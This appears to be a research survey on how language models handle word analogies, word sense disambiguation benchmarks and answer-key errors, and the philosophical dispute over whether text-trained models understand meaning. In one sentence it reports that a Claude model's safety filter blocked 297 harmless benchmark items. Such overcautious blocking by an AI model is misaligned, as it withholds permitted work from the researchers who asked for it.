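Liu and colleagues next asked what the better answers had in common. For each answer D, they measured the cosine between the vectors B − A and D − C in GloVe embeddings, which is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. Where a model's answers were closer to a parallelogram than people's, raters also tended to prefer them. A one-standard-deviation difference in this measure was associated with a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in the ratings, after controlling for word frequency and similarity to C. Less common words also received higher ratings, but words more similar to C did not, and if anything their ratings were lower. The same pattern held among the most common answers, where neither people's nor models' answers were rated higher overall.

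As a prediction of which answers people and models would give, the parallelogram did less well. GloVe's vocabulary has about 2.2 million words, and each rule ranks all of them. These are the percentages of answers that fell in the top 0.1% of each ranking, or roughly the first 2,200 words:

| Rule | People's answers | Models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| parallelogram | 78 | 86 |
| similarity to C | 84 | 89 |
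| nearest neighbour | 80 | 85 |

All three rules predicted the models better than they predicted people, and similarity to C predicted both best on average. But the parallelogram captured more of the human answers than similarity did within the first 30 or so words of the rankings, and more of the models' answers within the first 80. Its poor average comes largely from a few answers that it ranked extremely low. 1% of the human answers accounted for half of its average rank. The finding of Peterson and colleagues therefore holds, but it depends heavily on how much weight unusual answers are given.

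To test the geometry more directly, Liu and colleagues adjusted the GloVe embeddings to fit parallelograms better. They trained the adjustment on 123,454 other analogies, leaving out any word pair that had appeared in the answers under study. The parallelogram rule's first choice then matched 9.8% of human answers, up from 4.8%, and 13.0% of the models' answers, up from 6.3%. The correlation between the rule's predictions and the ratings rose from 0.16 to 0.24. This supports the idea that raters respond to something like a parallelogram, though most of the variation in the ratings remains unexplained.

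These results don't show that the language models calculate offsets, because a model can use another process to find answers that form good parallelograms in a different model's embeddings. Liu and colleagues also looked for parallelograms in the internal vectors of the four open-weight models. Those parallelograms predicted the ratings much less well than the ones in GloVe, with coefficients of 0.03 to 0.09 compared with 0.19.

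### Memory, association and the first pair

Before concluding that a model uses a relation, a tester has to rule out that it remembers the question. Webb and colleagues noted that the SAT questions had never been public, though some researchers had copies, and that the other three sets were in a file that anyone could download. They gave GPT-3 the first pair of a question to see whether it would continue with the second, and found no sign that it had memorised any. This is weak evidence that memory played no part, because a model that cannot recite a question may still assign the right answer a slightly higher probability from having seen it before.

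Liu and colleagues found that people had never given 58.9% of the models' distinct answers. For beggar : poverty :: child : ?, the models' top answer was "innocence", which no person gave. Such answers are unlikely to come from a memorised answer key, but they could still come from association, since "innocence" often goes with "child".

Association is harder to rule out than memory, because it also works on new questions. Ushio and colleagues measured it by removing information needed to compare two relations. They turned the Google analogies into multiple-choice questions with four word pairs to choose from, then hid one word of each choice. RoBERTa scored 93.6% on the full questions, 60.6% with the first word of each choice hidden, and 55.8% with the second hidden. Guessing would give 25%. A program that ignored the question and picked the pair whose words occur together most often scored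 57.4%. On the SAT questions, where a similar shortcut had already failed for Turney, the same program scored only 23.3%, close to chance.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, built such checks into the choice of questions. They combined pairs from a large database of facts into 50,000 analogies, such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell. Then they filtered the questions separately for each model:

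1. They asked who wrote *Persuasion* and who wrote *1984*, and dropped the question if the model did not know. A wrong answer to the analogy could then not be due to a missing fact.
2. They shortened the question to "1984 is to", and also tried it with only "Jane Austen" removed. If the model still said "George Orwell", they dropped the question, because it could be answered without the relation.

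Each of the three models was left with fewer than 2,700 questions and answered between 43% and 57% of them correctly. These low scores are weak evidence of how well the models complete analogies in general, because the second filter removes questions that are easy for the model. But they show that a model can have learned both facts and still fail to complete the analogy.

Even with the filters, a model may answer correctly without using the relation in the first pair. "Jane Austen" shows that the answer should be a person, and George Orwell may be the person the model associates most strongly with *1984*. Embeddings had a similar weakness with countries and their capitals. A test for this could use a false first pair of the same type, such as *Persuasion* and Charles Dickens. If the model answered "George Orwell" just as often, it would need only the type of answer and not the relation.

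Another useful control keeps the third word and changes the relation:

| Question | Answer from the relation | Answer from "dog" alone |
|---|---|---|
| cat : kitten :: dog : ? | puppy | puppy |
| cat : meow :: dog : ? | bark | puppy |

A program that ignores the first pair must give the same answer both times, so it can get at most one of the two right. But these examples are familiar, so a model might still have memorized both analogies. A tester would therefore need pairs that are unlikely to have appeared together, as in the questions that Lee and colleagues assembled from separate facts.

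### Looking inside the model

Some researchers have looked for the relation in a model's internal vectors instead of inferring it from the answers. In 2023, two groups, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, studied prompts that contain several solved examples of one task, such as giving the opposite of a word. From the model's activity as it processed the examples, they extracted a compact vector that represents the task, which Todd's group called a function vector. Unlike an offset between two particular words, this vector comes from the model's processing of a whole prompt. Its existence suggests that a model can represent "opposite of" separately from the words in any one pair. But Lee and colleagues point out that this research mostly covers simple tasks and doesn't explain how a model uses the vectors in harder reasoning.

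Lee and colleagues therefore traced how three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the largest being Qwen2.5-14B, processed the relation in their filtered analogies. These models process text in layers, and in each layer every word has a vector that can take in information from earlier words. They blocked this flow from one word at a time to the end of the question, where the model produces its answer. Blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers disrupted the answers most, while blocking "Persuasion" made little difference, so information about the first pair seems to collect at its second word.

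To find out what that information was, they copied the vector for "Jane Austen" into a second prompt, which gave solved examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and ended with "Persuasion is to", followed by the copied vector. If the model continued with "author of", they counted the relation as present. They used a different prompt to test for facts about the person. The facts were present whether or not the model had solved the analogy, but the relation was missing much more often when it had failed. The method may overstate what the vector contains, because the second prompt also includes *Persuasion* and the model could work out the relation while processing that prompt. That alone would not explain why the relation was missing more often after failures.

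Lee and colleagues then tried to repair the failures for three relations: author, composer and official language. They first replaced the opening pair in the prompt with one from a question that the model had answered correctly. For example, a different book and its author might replace *Persuasion* and Jane Austen. For the errors that remained, they copied the vector of the second word, here the author's name, to the position of "as", which links the two halves of the question. The percentages of errors repaired were:

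| Repair | Gemma 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| new first pair | 38.4 | 35.6 | 32.3 |
| copied vector, remaining errors | 38.1 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| both steps together | 61.9 | 55.3 | 49.8 |

The first step suggests that about a third of the errors arose because the model had not extracted the relation from the original pair. The success of the second suggests that in other cases the relation was available but did not reach the part of the question where the model had to use it. People, by contrast, usually apply a relation easily once they have identified it. The figures for the copied vector are a best case, because Lee and colleagues tried every combination of layers and reported the one that corrected the most errors. Even so, 38% to 50% of the errors remained after both steps, although the models had learned all the facts that the questions required.

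## Large language models and the sense answer keys, 2023 to 2026

When researchers began testing general language models on word sense disambiguation (WSD), specialised systems already scored above 80%. In the usual prompt, the model chooses among a word's dictionary definitions. By 2026 the best models matched the answer key so often that mistakes in the key accounted for a large part of their apparent errors.

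### The first scores

The early results are hard to compare. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) lists a macro F1 of 73.3 for GPT-3.5 in 2023 and an accuracy of 70.4% for GPT-4 in a later multiple-choice test. GPT-4 was not necessarily the weaker model, because the two studies used different items and measures, and the second took its senses from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary network.

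Kibria, Dipta and Adnan (2024), in *On Functional Competence of LLMs for Linguistic Disambiguation*, used well-known WSD data sets to look for weaknesses in four models. Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, describe those models' scores as relatively low, but object that the scoring could not handle replies in an unexpected format. Some correct choices may therefore have earned no credit.

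Open-weight models of 2024 also trailed the specialised systems unless they had been trained for the task. *Exploring the Word Sense Disambiguation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Basile, Siciliani and colleagues, 2025) used prompts that listed numbered meanings of a word, such as four for "art" in "the art of change-ringing". On English items, with no solved examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 scored 55.9% with 8 billion parameters, 75.2% with 70 billion and 75.3% with 405 billion. After Basile and colleagues trained the smallest model on labelled sentences, it beat all the others. Philippov and colleagues give its English score as 86.5%. The training may have taught it to use context better, or only to divide senses the same way as the answer key.

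Small models can also gain from training on explanations. Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough (2026), in *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs*, trained models of up to four billion parameters to give reasons before choosing a sense. In a sentence about a match, a player and a bag, for example, the nearby words suggest that "bat" means the sports equipment. On FEWS, a data set with many rare senses, the best of these models did about as well as GPT-4-Turbo when the latter was given no solved examples.

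### Twenty prompts and four test sets

Meconi and colleagues conducted the most thorough study of this period, testing 16 models, from one billion parameters up to DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Each model had to repeat the definition it chose from a list, and a program matched the reply to the listed definition whose words overlapped most with it. In a manual check, the program identified the intended choice more than 99.9% of the time.

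They first tried 20 wordings of the prompt on the SemEval-2007 items. GPT-4o scored between 66.8% and 72.1%, depending on the wording, and a one-billion-parameter Llama between 31.2% and 52.5%. For the main tests they used the wording with the best average, which asks the model to read the sentence, choose the correct dictionary definition and return nothing else. These are F1 scores without solved examples:

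| System | Corrected main test | hardEN | 42D | New news items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 45.6 | 76.8 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4 | 37.8 | 71.3 | 81.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.9 | 43.7 | 70.0 | 81.1 |
| ConSeC | 83.0 | 7.4 | 56.6 | 82.2 |

With three solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 83.2% on the main test, level with ConSeC, the best specialised system in the comparison. ConSeC led by 88.5% to 85.0% on the 4,582 main-test items that are not in hardEN, and GPT-4o did better on the rest.

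The hardEN column exaggerates GPT-4o's advantage, because earlier specialised systems had all missed those items. 42D gives a fairer comparison, because its items were chosen for their rare senses and not because any system had missed them. GPT-4o led ConSeC there by 20 points and came within three points of the 79.6% agreement rate between two linguists.

A language model may have seen the older tests and their answers in its training text. To check this, Meconi and colleagues had people label 5,549 words in 1,000 sentences from news sources. ConSeC, whose training data are known, scored 0.8 points lower on the new items than on the main test, while GPT-4o scored 2.0 points higher. If GPT-4o had relied on memorised answers, its score should have fallen relative to ConSeC's. The new items may suit GPT-4o better for other reasons, but its score on the older test does not appear to come from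 memory.

The order of the definitions mainly affected the weakest model. Shuffling them at random lowered the one-billion-parameter Llama's score from 56.3% to 40.4%, but GPT-4o's by only one point. The small Llama had therefore often relied on a definition's place in the list.

### An expert on the same 400 items

GPT-4o matched ConSeC but still scored below a human expert. On a random 400 items from the main test, an expert in lexical semantics scored 91.25% and GPT-4o scored 82.5%. Meconi and colleagues, who ran the comparison, sorted the errors into borderline cases, which they blamed on WordNet's fine distinctions, and serious ones that an expert would be unlikely to make. A second expert checked the sorting blind.

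| Result | GPT-4o | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 330 | 365 |
| borderline error | 45 | 33 |
| serious error | 25 | 2 |

In one serious error, GPT-4o read a sentence about a stranger who "started to cross the street" and chose the sense of "start" that means to jump in surprise. Serious errors account for 23 of the 35 items by which GPT-4o trailed the expert, so most of the gap came from misreading the sentence. GPT-4o's 45 borderline errors look more like a difference in taste, since the expert made only a third of the same 45 errors.

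Meconi and colleagues also let the models answer without a list of definitions. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B had to write a dictionary-style definition of a word in its sentence, explain the word freely, or write three new sentences that used it in the same sense. An expert judged the results. These are the percentages that showed a correct understanding of the word:

| Task | GPT-4o, main test | Llama, main test | GPT-4o, 42D | Llama, 42D |
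|---|---|---|---|---|
| definition | 90 | 85 | 81 | 73 |
| free explanation | 96 | 96 | 97 | 84 |
| new sentences | 93 | 93 | 92 | 81 |

Llama scored 98% for free explanations on the news items, the highest figure in the study. A second expert judged 100 items and agreed well with the first, with a kappa of about 0.79 for definitions and 0.80 for explanations. The 42D sample is small, so a single item changes a score by 2.7 points.

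The free explanations scored well partly because the judge could accept any sensible wording. If WordNet separates two closely related senses, an explanation can fit both and still count as good, whereas a choice from the list is either right or wrong. Even so, the results are consistent, since about 94% of GPT-4o's choices from the list were free of serious error and 96% of its explanations were good. In one failure, GPT-4o was supposed to write a sentence using "ringer" to mean someone who rings church bells, but it called chess grandmasters "ringers".

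Programs score such answers unreliably. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RoDEval*, give the example of "research", which the key defines as "systematic investigation to establish facts". A model's longer definition had the same meaning but scored only 0.36 out of 1 on a measure of shared words. They proposed a measure that compares sentence embeddings and adds a bonus for less common words. It gives paraphrases higher scores, but the bonus does not measure whether a definition is correct.

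### Consistency and confidence

A model may know a word's sense or may have picked the right option because of where it stood in the list. RoDEval is a set of measures that Zhang and colleagues designed to separate the two. They moved the correct definition to different parts of the list and counted the words on which a model reached a given accuracy in every arrangement. With the required accuracy set at 100%, the results, in percent, were:

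| Model | Ordinary F1 | Words right in every arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.9 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.3 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 71.7 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.9 | 58.2 |

The stricter count reverses the ranking of the three larger models and shows that the smallest model's F1 depended heavily on the arrangement. Zhang and colleagues interpret the last column as the share of words whose senses a model has fully learned, but this overstates the result. The words that DeepSeek-V3 handled well occurred fewer than two times each on average, so the test usually covers only one or two senses of a word.

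A second measure, the robustness score, is 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across prompts and arrangements. GPT-4o averaged 0.975, so its accuracy typically varied by about 2.5 percentage points. The score doesn't always reflect changes in individual answers. A model that got 70% of the items right in each of two arrangements would have a robustness score of 1 even if it got different items right each time.

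To measure reliability, Zhang and colleagues first asked each model whether it could disambiguate a word and then tested it. The score is the probability that the model is right, given that it said yes:

P(right | yes) = P(yes | right) × P(right) / P(yes)

On the SemEval-2007 items, GPT-4o answered yes 90% of the time. It was right on 70% of those items and on 70% of all items, so its "yes" didn't help a user judge whether to trust the answer. DeepSeek-V3 answered yes for only 55% of the items and was right on 75% of those, compared with 66% overall. Its self-assessment was somewhat useful there, but on three of the other four data sets it was no better a guide than GPT-4o's.

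### Three lexicographers and 363 doubtful labels

In 2022 a linguist corrected the main test's answer key, which left 4,917 items. The corrected key still contained mistakes, which mattered more as models improved. If 4% of the labels are wrong, a model that scores 80% makes many more errors than the key contains, but a model that scores 95% may make about as many.

Philippov and colleagues, most of whom work at Glite, a company that makes a dictionary for language learners, used models to find labels worth checking. Eight variants of GPT-5.5 answered every item, and the 363 items on which at least six disagreed with the label went to human review. Three professional lexicographers, one of them a co-author of the study, then each independently chose a sense for every reviewed item or replied that none fitted.

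The lexicographers did not see the existing label or know which sense a model had chosen, but the screen highlighted the senses marked as plausible in the earlier annotation or by the models. They were warned in the instructions that the right answer might not be highlighted, but nobody measured whether the highlighting influenced their choices.

A label needed the support of at least two of the three lexicographers. Under this rule, Philippov and colleagues changed 211 labels, kept 96 and removed 56 items. In 27 of the removed items, at least two lexicographers had found no answer possible, and in the other 29 all three had disagreed with one another. The 96 unchanged labels show that the lexicographers did not simply defer to the models. The revised test, lexEN, has 4,861 items.

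One of the corrected items is the sentence "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth." The old answer key labeled "study" as the activity of examining something closely. The sentence alone could also mean a written document, and because the next sentence refers to "the report", all three lexicographers chose that sense. In another item, companies bid for "auctioned fields". These were oil fields, but the old key gave the sense of cleared farmland.

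Some of the removed items had no right answer in WordNet. In one, a writer wished that political leaders were "mute" instead of eloquently concerned, but WordNet's only sense for the adjective was unable to speak because of deafness. Earlier systems had lost or gained a point on this item for choosing that sense.

### The same answers on three keys

Philippov and colleagues then scored each system's answers three times, with the original key, the 2022 key and the lexEN key. The answers and the 4,861 items stayed the same, so any change in the score comes from the labels. The accuracies in percent include these:

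| System | Original key | 2022 key | lexEN key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.2 | 81.0 | 82.7 |
| ConSeC | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| BEM | 76.6 | 79.3 | 79.7 |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| first sense in WordNet | 58.9 | 61.3 | 61.6 |

GPT-5.5 scored lower than SANDWiCH, a specialised system from 2025, on the original key but led it by ten points on the lexEN key. Anyone who used only the original key would have concluded that general models had not yet caught up with specialised ones. The 2022 key also allows a rough comparison with the expert in the earlier study, who scored 91.25% on 400 of its items. By mid-2026, the three leading models scored about 92% on nearly the whole test.

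The results come from SenseBench, a public test program and leaderboard that had 57 models when the study appeared. The standard prompt gives the model the target sentence with five sentences before it and one after, and lists each sense with its definition, synonyms and examples. The model replies with a number. The published runs are from June and July 2026 and do not cover models released later that year. Claude's safety filter blocked 297 items, which Philippov and colleagues gave to another Claude model, Opus 4.8.

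The top three models scored too closely to rank with confidence. GPT-5.5 led Claude Fable 5 by 0.39 points (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.95). The models differed much more in price. GPT-5.5 cost about $10,700 per million items at its highest setting, while Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, scored 92.4% for about $35.

### The objection to a panel of GPT models

A panel of GPT-5.5 variants selected the items for review, and GPT-5.5 then came first on the revised key. A label could be corrected only if the panel disagreed with it, so the procedure was bound to find errors that had lowered GPT-5.5's score but would miss wrong labels that GPT-5.5 also gave. On the final key, 190 of GPT-5.5's answers changed from wrong to right and 5 changed from right to wrong.

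Philippov and colleagues answer that other models gained nearly as much as GPT-5.5. Between the last two keys, GPT-5.5's score rose by 3.8 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 2.8, and Claude Fable 5's by 3.3, although Claude came out after the panel had finished its work. On the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the test, Claude scored 68.1% and GPT-5.5 66.1%. If the key merely reproduced GPT-5.5's choices, GPT-5.5 should have scored highest on those items. The specialised systems hardly gained, and SANDWiCH lost 0.9 points.

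Given these replies, a bias towards GPT-5.5 in particular is unlikely to explain much of the result. The replies are less convincing against a bias shared by all large language models, which learn from similar text and tend to make the same mistakes. In "180-page negotiation text", for example, all three leading models took "negotiation" to mean the talks, while all three lexicographers chose the activity of negotiating.

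The 4,554 labels that nobody reviewed are the larger uncertainty. GPT-5.5 agreed with about 98% of them, as expected, because the panel would have flagged many of the labels it disagreed with. Five model families outside the panel unanimously disputed only 16 of these labels, and four of the five disputed 51. This suggests that few mistakes remain, but the evidence comes only from other models. To estimate how many wrong labels remain, lexicographers would have to check a random sample of unflagged items.

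The same selection weakens the argument that the leading models had not memorised the public keys. A model that had memorised them should repeat the old labels and lose points when the labels change, but the leading models gained points. GPT-5.5 was almost certain to gain, because items on which its variants repeated the old label never reached the lexicographers. Claude's results are better evidence, with 177 items gained and 17 lost, although the items still came from a panel of similar models.

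### Random order

SenseBench normally lists a word's senses from most to least frequent. Always picking the first sense would score 61.6%, so the order might have helped the models. Philippov and colleagues retested five of the models with the senses in random order, which lowered the score for always picking the first to 25.2%.

Changing the order of the listed senses lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.23 points on average. Claude Opus 4.8 lost the most, at 0.76 points, and two models gained slightly. The models chose the same sense in both orders about 96% of the time. Position in the list therefore cannot be the main source of the high scores, but the models may still prefer common senses, since they may be able to identify those senses without seeing them listed first.

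### How far lexicographers agree

All three lexicographers chose the same WordNet sense for only 35.5% of the 363 reviewed items. Pairs of lexicographers agreed on 54% of the items on average. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.537.

The kappa is close to the plain pairwise agreement because Philippov and colleagues treated every sense of every word as a separate category, which makes the expected chance agreement less than 2%. But an annotator chooses only among the senses of one word, and two people who guess will often agree if the word has few. Adjusting chance agreement for the number of senses of each item gives a kappa of 0.43.

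Many of the disagreements were about fine distinctions. One sentence about a court ruling said there was "no evidence" that passion had driven the jury. Two lexicographers chose the everyday sense of "evidence" (grounds for belief), and the third chose the legal sense. Philippov and colleagues regraded the same choices with a coarser inventory that Glite had developed for its dictionary and that combines these two senses. Complete agreement rose to 63.1%. Kappa rose to 0.740, or to 0.60 with the stricter calculation of chance agreement.

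These figures describe the hardest items, which the panel selected because models' answers differed from the labels. They do not estimate how often lexicographers would agree on the whole test.

Coarser senses also raised the models' scores. On all 4,861 items, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 reached 98.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 98.6%. The accuracy of always choosing the first sense rose too, from 61.6% to 76.6%, so part of the improvement was automatic. To find out how much, Philippov and colleagues merged senses at random, in groups of the same sizes as Glite's. On the 307 reviewed items, random merging raised the three models' accuracy by 9 to 10 points on average, while the Glite groups raised it by 19 to 22. About half of the gain came from merging the particular senses the models confused.

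The three models scored highest with Glite's groups, averaging 87.0% on the reviewed items, compared with between 78% and 81% with three public inventories. The company has an interest in its own inventory doing well, but the groups also came closest to how five professional dictionaries divide 100 common words.

Agreement between models and lexicographers depends on the same choice of senses. These are the average kappas between pairs on the 307 reviewed items:

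| Pair | WordNet senses | Glite senses |
|---|---|---|
| two lexicographers | 0.600 | 0.805 |
| a lexicographer and a model | 0.549 | 0.812 |
| two models | 0.788 | 0.932 |

With WordNet's senses, the models agreed with the lexicographers significantly less than the lexicographers agreed with each other. The difference disappeared with coarser senses and was not significant with any of the three public inventories. The human figures are slightly inflated, because the test included only items on which at least two lexicographers had agreed. In both columns, the models agreed with each other far more than they agreed with people, so agreement between several models is weak evidence that an answer is right.

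This is new support for Kilgarriff's doubts about fixed lists of senses when the senses are fine-grained. Professionals given the same list and context often disagreed about items that have only one correct answer in a benchmark. But the coarser results show that much of the disagreement was about how to divide a meaning they understood in the same way.

### Relabelling SemCor

If the test labels contained mistakes, the training labels probably did too. BEM, ESCHER and ConSeC were all trained on SemCor. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 choose a new label for each of SemCor's 226,036 labelled words, at a cost of $866. The new label differed from the old one for 21.3% of the words, and for about 30% of the verbs. Gemma 4 31B relabelled SemCor separately, and its labels differed from the old ones at nearly the same rate. No lexicographer checked the new labels, so these are not error rates.

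The researchers then retrained the three systems on GPT-5.5's labels and changed nothing else. The accuracies in percent were:

| System | Original key, old training labels | Original key, new training labels | 2022 key, old training labels | 2022 key, new training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7 | 81.1 | 77.2 | 83.3 |
| ESCHER | 79.6 | 82.4 | 79.3 | 84.8 |
| ConSeC | 81.6 | 84.1 | 82.3 | 87.6 |

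People made both answer keys before GPT-5.5 existed. The retrained systems matched these keys better, which is good evidence that the new training labels were more accurate overall, since labels that merely reflected GPT-5.5's quirks should have made the systems match less well. The result doesn't show that every label change was a correction.

Nearly all of the improvement came from less common senses. The three systems gained between 11.7 and 17.6 points on items where WordNet's first sense is wrong, and lost between 0.5 and 3.3 points where it is right. The new labels used the first sense in 68.1% of cases, down from 73.7%. SemCor's annotators had apparently chosen the first sense too readily, and the systems had learned to do the same. On 42D, BEM gained 23 points.

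The bias towards common senses, which critics had attributed to the systems, therefore came partly from the training data. The age of the systems also contributed. Philippov and colleagues built a modern version of BEM, with newer encoders and more surrounding text. Trained on the original SemCor, it scored 80.8% on the original key, about three points more than their copy of BEM. With the new labels it reached 83.6%. It can process a million items for about 13 cents, because it calculates the vectors of all the definitions once and reuses them.

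### What the supplied list does for a model

All SenseBench scores come from a task that gives the model a marked word and a list of its senses. The model only has to recognise which definition fits best, so it can pick the "document" sense of "study" by eliminating the others, even if it did not already know that sense. It also never has to notice that the right sense is missing from the list, because Philippov and colleagues removed such items, including the one with "mute".

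For these reasons they call their scores an upper bound on how well the same models would do at supplying the WordNet sense without a list. That task would test knowledge of which senses WordNet distinguishes as well as understanding of the sentence. The bound applies only to supplying WordNet senses. Llama's free explanations were right up to 98% of the time without a list, because the judge did not require WordNet's distinctions.

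Word sense induction, the task of sorting a word's uses into senses without a predefined list, is harder to do and to score than sorting them with one. A program has to decide how many senses a word has, whereas the WordNet list fixed that number in advance for every model on SenseBench. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2025) improved on the previous best system by 3.3% on their test set but still concluded that the task was unsolved (*In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*).

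## The dispute over what word-level scores show about understanding, 1997 to 2026

In 1997 the philosopher Diego Marconi named two abilities involved in knowing what a word means. Inferential competence is the ability to relate words to other words, for example by giving a definition or concluding that an aardvark is an animal. Referential competence is the ability to apply words to things, for example by pointing out an aardvark at a zoo. Someone may know that aardvarks are African mammals that eat ants but fail to recognise one, or recognise them on sight but know almost nothing about them. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* (2023) uses the distinction to argue that models trained only on text know something of what words mean, although they lack referential knowledge.

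The standard word-level tests measure mainly inferential competence. The right-hand column below gives made-up questions that would measure the referential kind.

| Test | What the system relates | Referential counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| word sense disambiguation | "shot" in a sentence and a written definition | Which photograph shows a flu shot? |
| hypernym discovery | "poodle" and "dog" | Which of these animals are dogs? |
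| lexical entailment | "dog" and "animal" | Is there an animal in this scene? |
| four-term analogy | "cat", "kitten", "dog" and "puppy" | Which picture goes with the dog as the kitten goes with the cat? |

A system could answer everything in the middle column without connecting a single word to an object. The 2026 experiment in which a language model had to recognise pictured sparrows as birds is a rare exception.

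Researchers disagree about whether inferential competence alone counts as understanding. In a 2022 survey of people who work on language processing, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known argument that text is not enough. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. In symbols, meaning is a set of pairs

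M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the purposes for which people use expressions. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. A program that learns only by predicting text sees a great many expressions and no intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn the relation, however much text it has.

They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting the replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It can keep up small talk, because the replies only have to be coherent. But when the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus cannot build one, because it doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to. When she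 asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it has no useful answer. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question in December 2019.

The argument is strongest on referential competence. A model trained on English text and many photographs, with nothing to link the two, could not count the jumping dogs in a new photograph, because nothing in its training shows which shapes the word "dog" applies to. Yet the gap between learning from text and knowing what words refer to may be smaller than this example suggests. Two studies from 2021 found that models trained on text had learned much of how colours relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to match their colour words to real colours. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) goes further, arguing that the statistics of text can themselves carry implicit grounding,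 a link between words and the world.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would eventually use language differently from someone who knows what the words refer to. Chatbots now give sensible answers to questions like the one about the bear, which counts against that prediction. But they are not a clean test of the argument, which covers only systems trained on nothing but text prediction. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from photographs, records of interaction, or pairs of sentences that people have labelled as entailing one another. Most chatbots in 2026 have had additional training of this kind. The argument therefore does not rule out that a high score from one of them reflects understanding, and such a score does not refute the argument.

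### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that reference is the key to meaning. Their example is the postage stamp. Most people picture a small piece of paper, but a stamp could be made of glass, exist only online or be larger than a house. Roughly, something is a stamp if one pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The meaning of "stamp" therefore depends on "payment", "letter" and "delivery". When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

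On this view, known as conceptual role theory, a model that has learned how concepts are related has learned part of what words mean. Text can convey these relations because its writers' concepts were related in those ways. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. If they are right, questions about hypernyms and entailment test part of meaning itself.

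Some of Piantadosi and Hill's other examples are less effective against Bender and Koller. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have meanings but no object to point at, which is a problem only for those who equate meaning with reference. Bender and Koller do not, since the communicative intents in their account can concern bank accounts or a purely hypothetical world. Piantadosi and Hill argue more convincingly that meaning comes in degrees. People used "water" meaningfully for centuries before anyone knew its chemical composition, and the discovery enriched a concept they already had. Similarly, a system that cannot pick out a coconut lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", but it may have other parts.

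Conceptual role theory also sets a standard that a model can fail to meet. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual roles traditionally involve complex patterns of inference, so an association between "dog" and "animal" is not enough. The model must also infer "animal" from "dog", and reverse the direction after "no". Language models of 2024 and earlier often judged inferences by whether the conclusion was familiar or its words were common, which suggests that they had learned these roles only in part. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the question is empirical and that answering it requires examining how a model's internal states relate to each other.

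Piantadosi and Hill also cite Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy, who argued in 2021 that models still needed reference, inference, more robust ways of combining concepts, more consistent abstract reasoning, and knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's choice of words. Word-level tests leave out this last requirement almost entirely. A listener who understands a request for the salt knows that the speaker wants it and will pass it, but no test question about word senses or hypernyms depends on what a speaker wants. The list is weaker as an argument that models have no meaning at all, because a system could have some of these abilities and lack others. Piantadosi and Hill treat them as improvements that would bring models closer to people.

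### Can a model's words refer?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a model's words may refer even if the model has only text. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would have said nothing, because they don't belong, as Luke does, to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself.

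The same holds for ordinary nouns. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false. So "beech" refers to beeches even when the speaker can't recognise one.

This answers the objection that form alone can't determine reference. A model's training text consists of words that people used to refer to things, and that history may be enough to connect the model's words to the same things. The argument works only if the model belongs to the community of speakers in the relevant sense, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. Membership might require at least an implicit intention to use words as other people do. Young children seem to have such an intention and ants do not, but it is much harder to tell whether language models do.

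Even if a model's words refer, the model may lack referential competence, the ability to identify what they refer to. Luke can refer to Peano without being able to tell him from Gödel, and a person whose word "beech" refers to beeches may be unable to find one. Bender and Koller and Mandelkern and Linzen could both be right, because the first pair ask whether a system can learn the link between words and things, while the second ask only whether the link exists.

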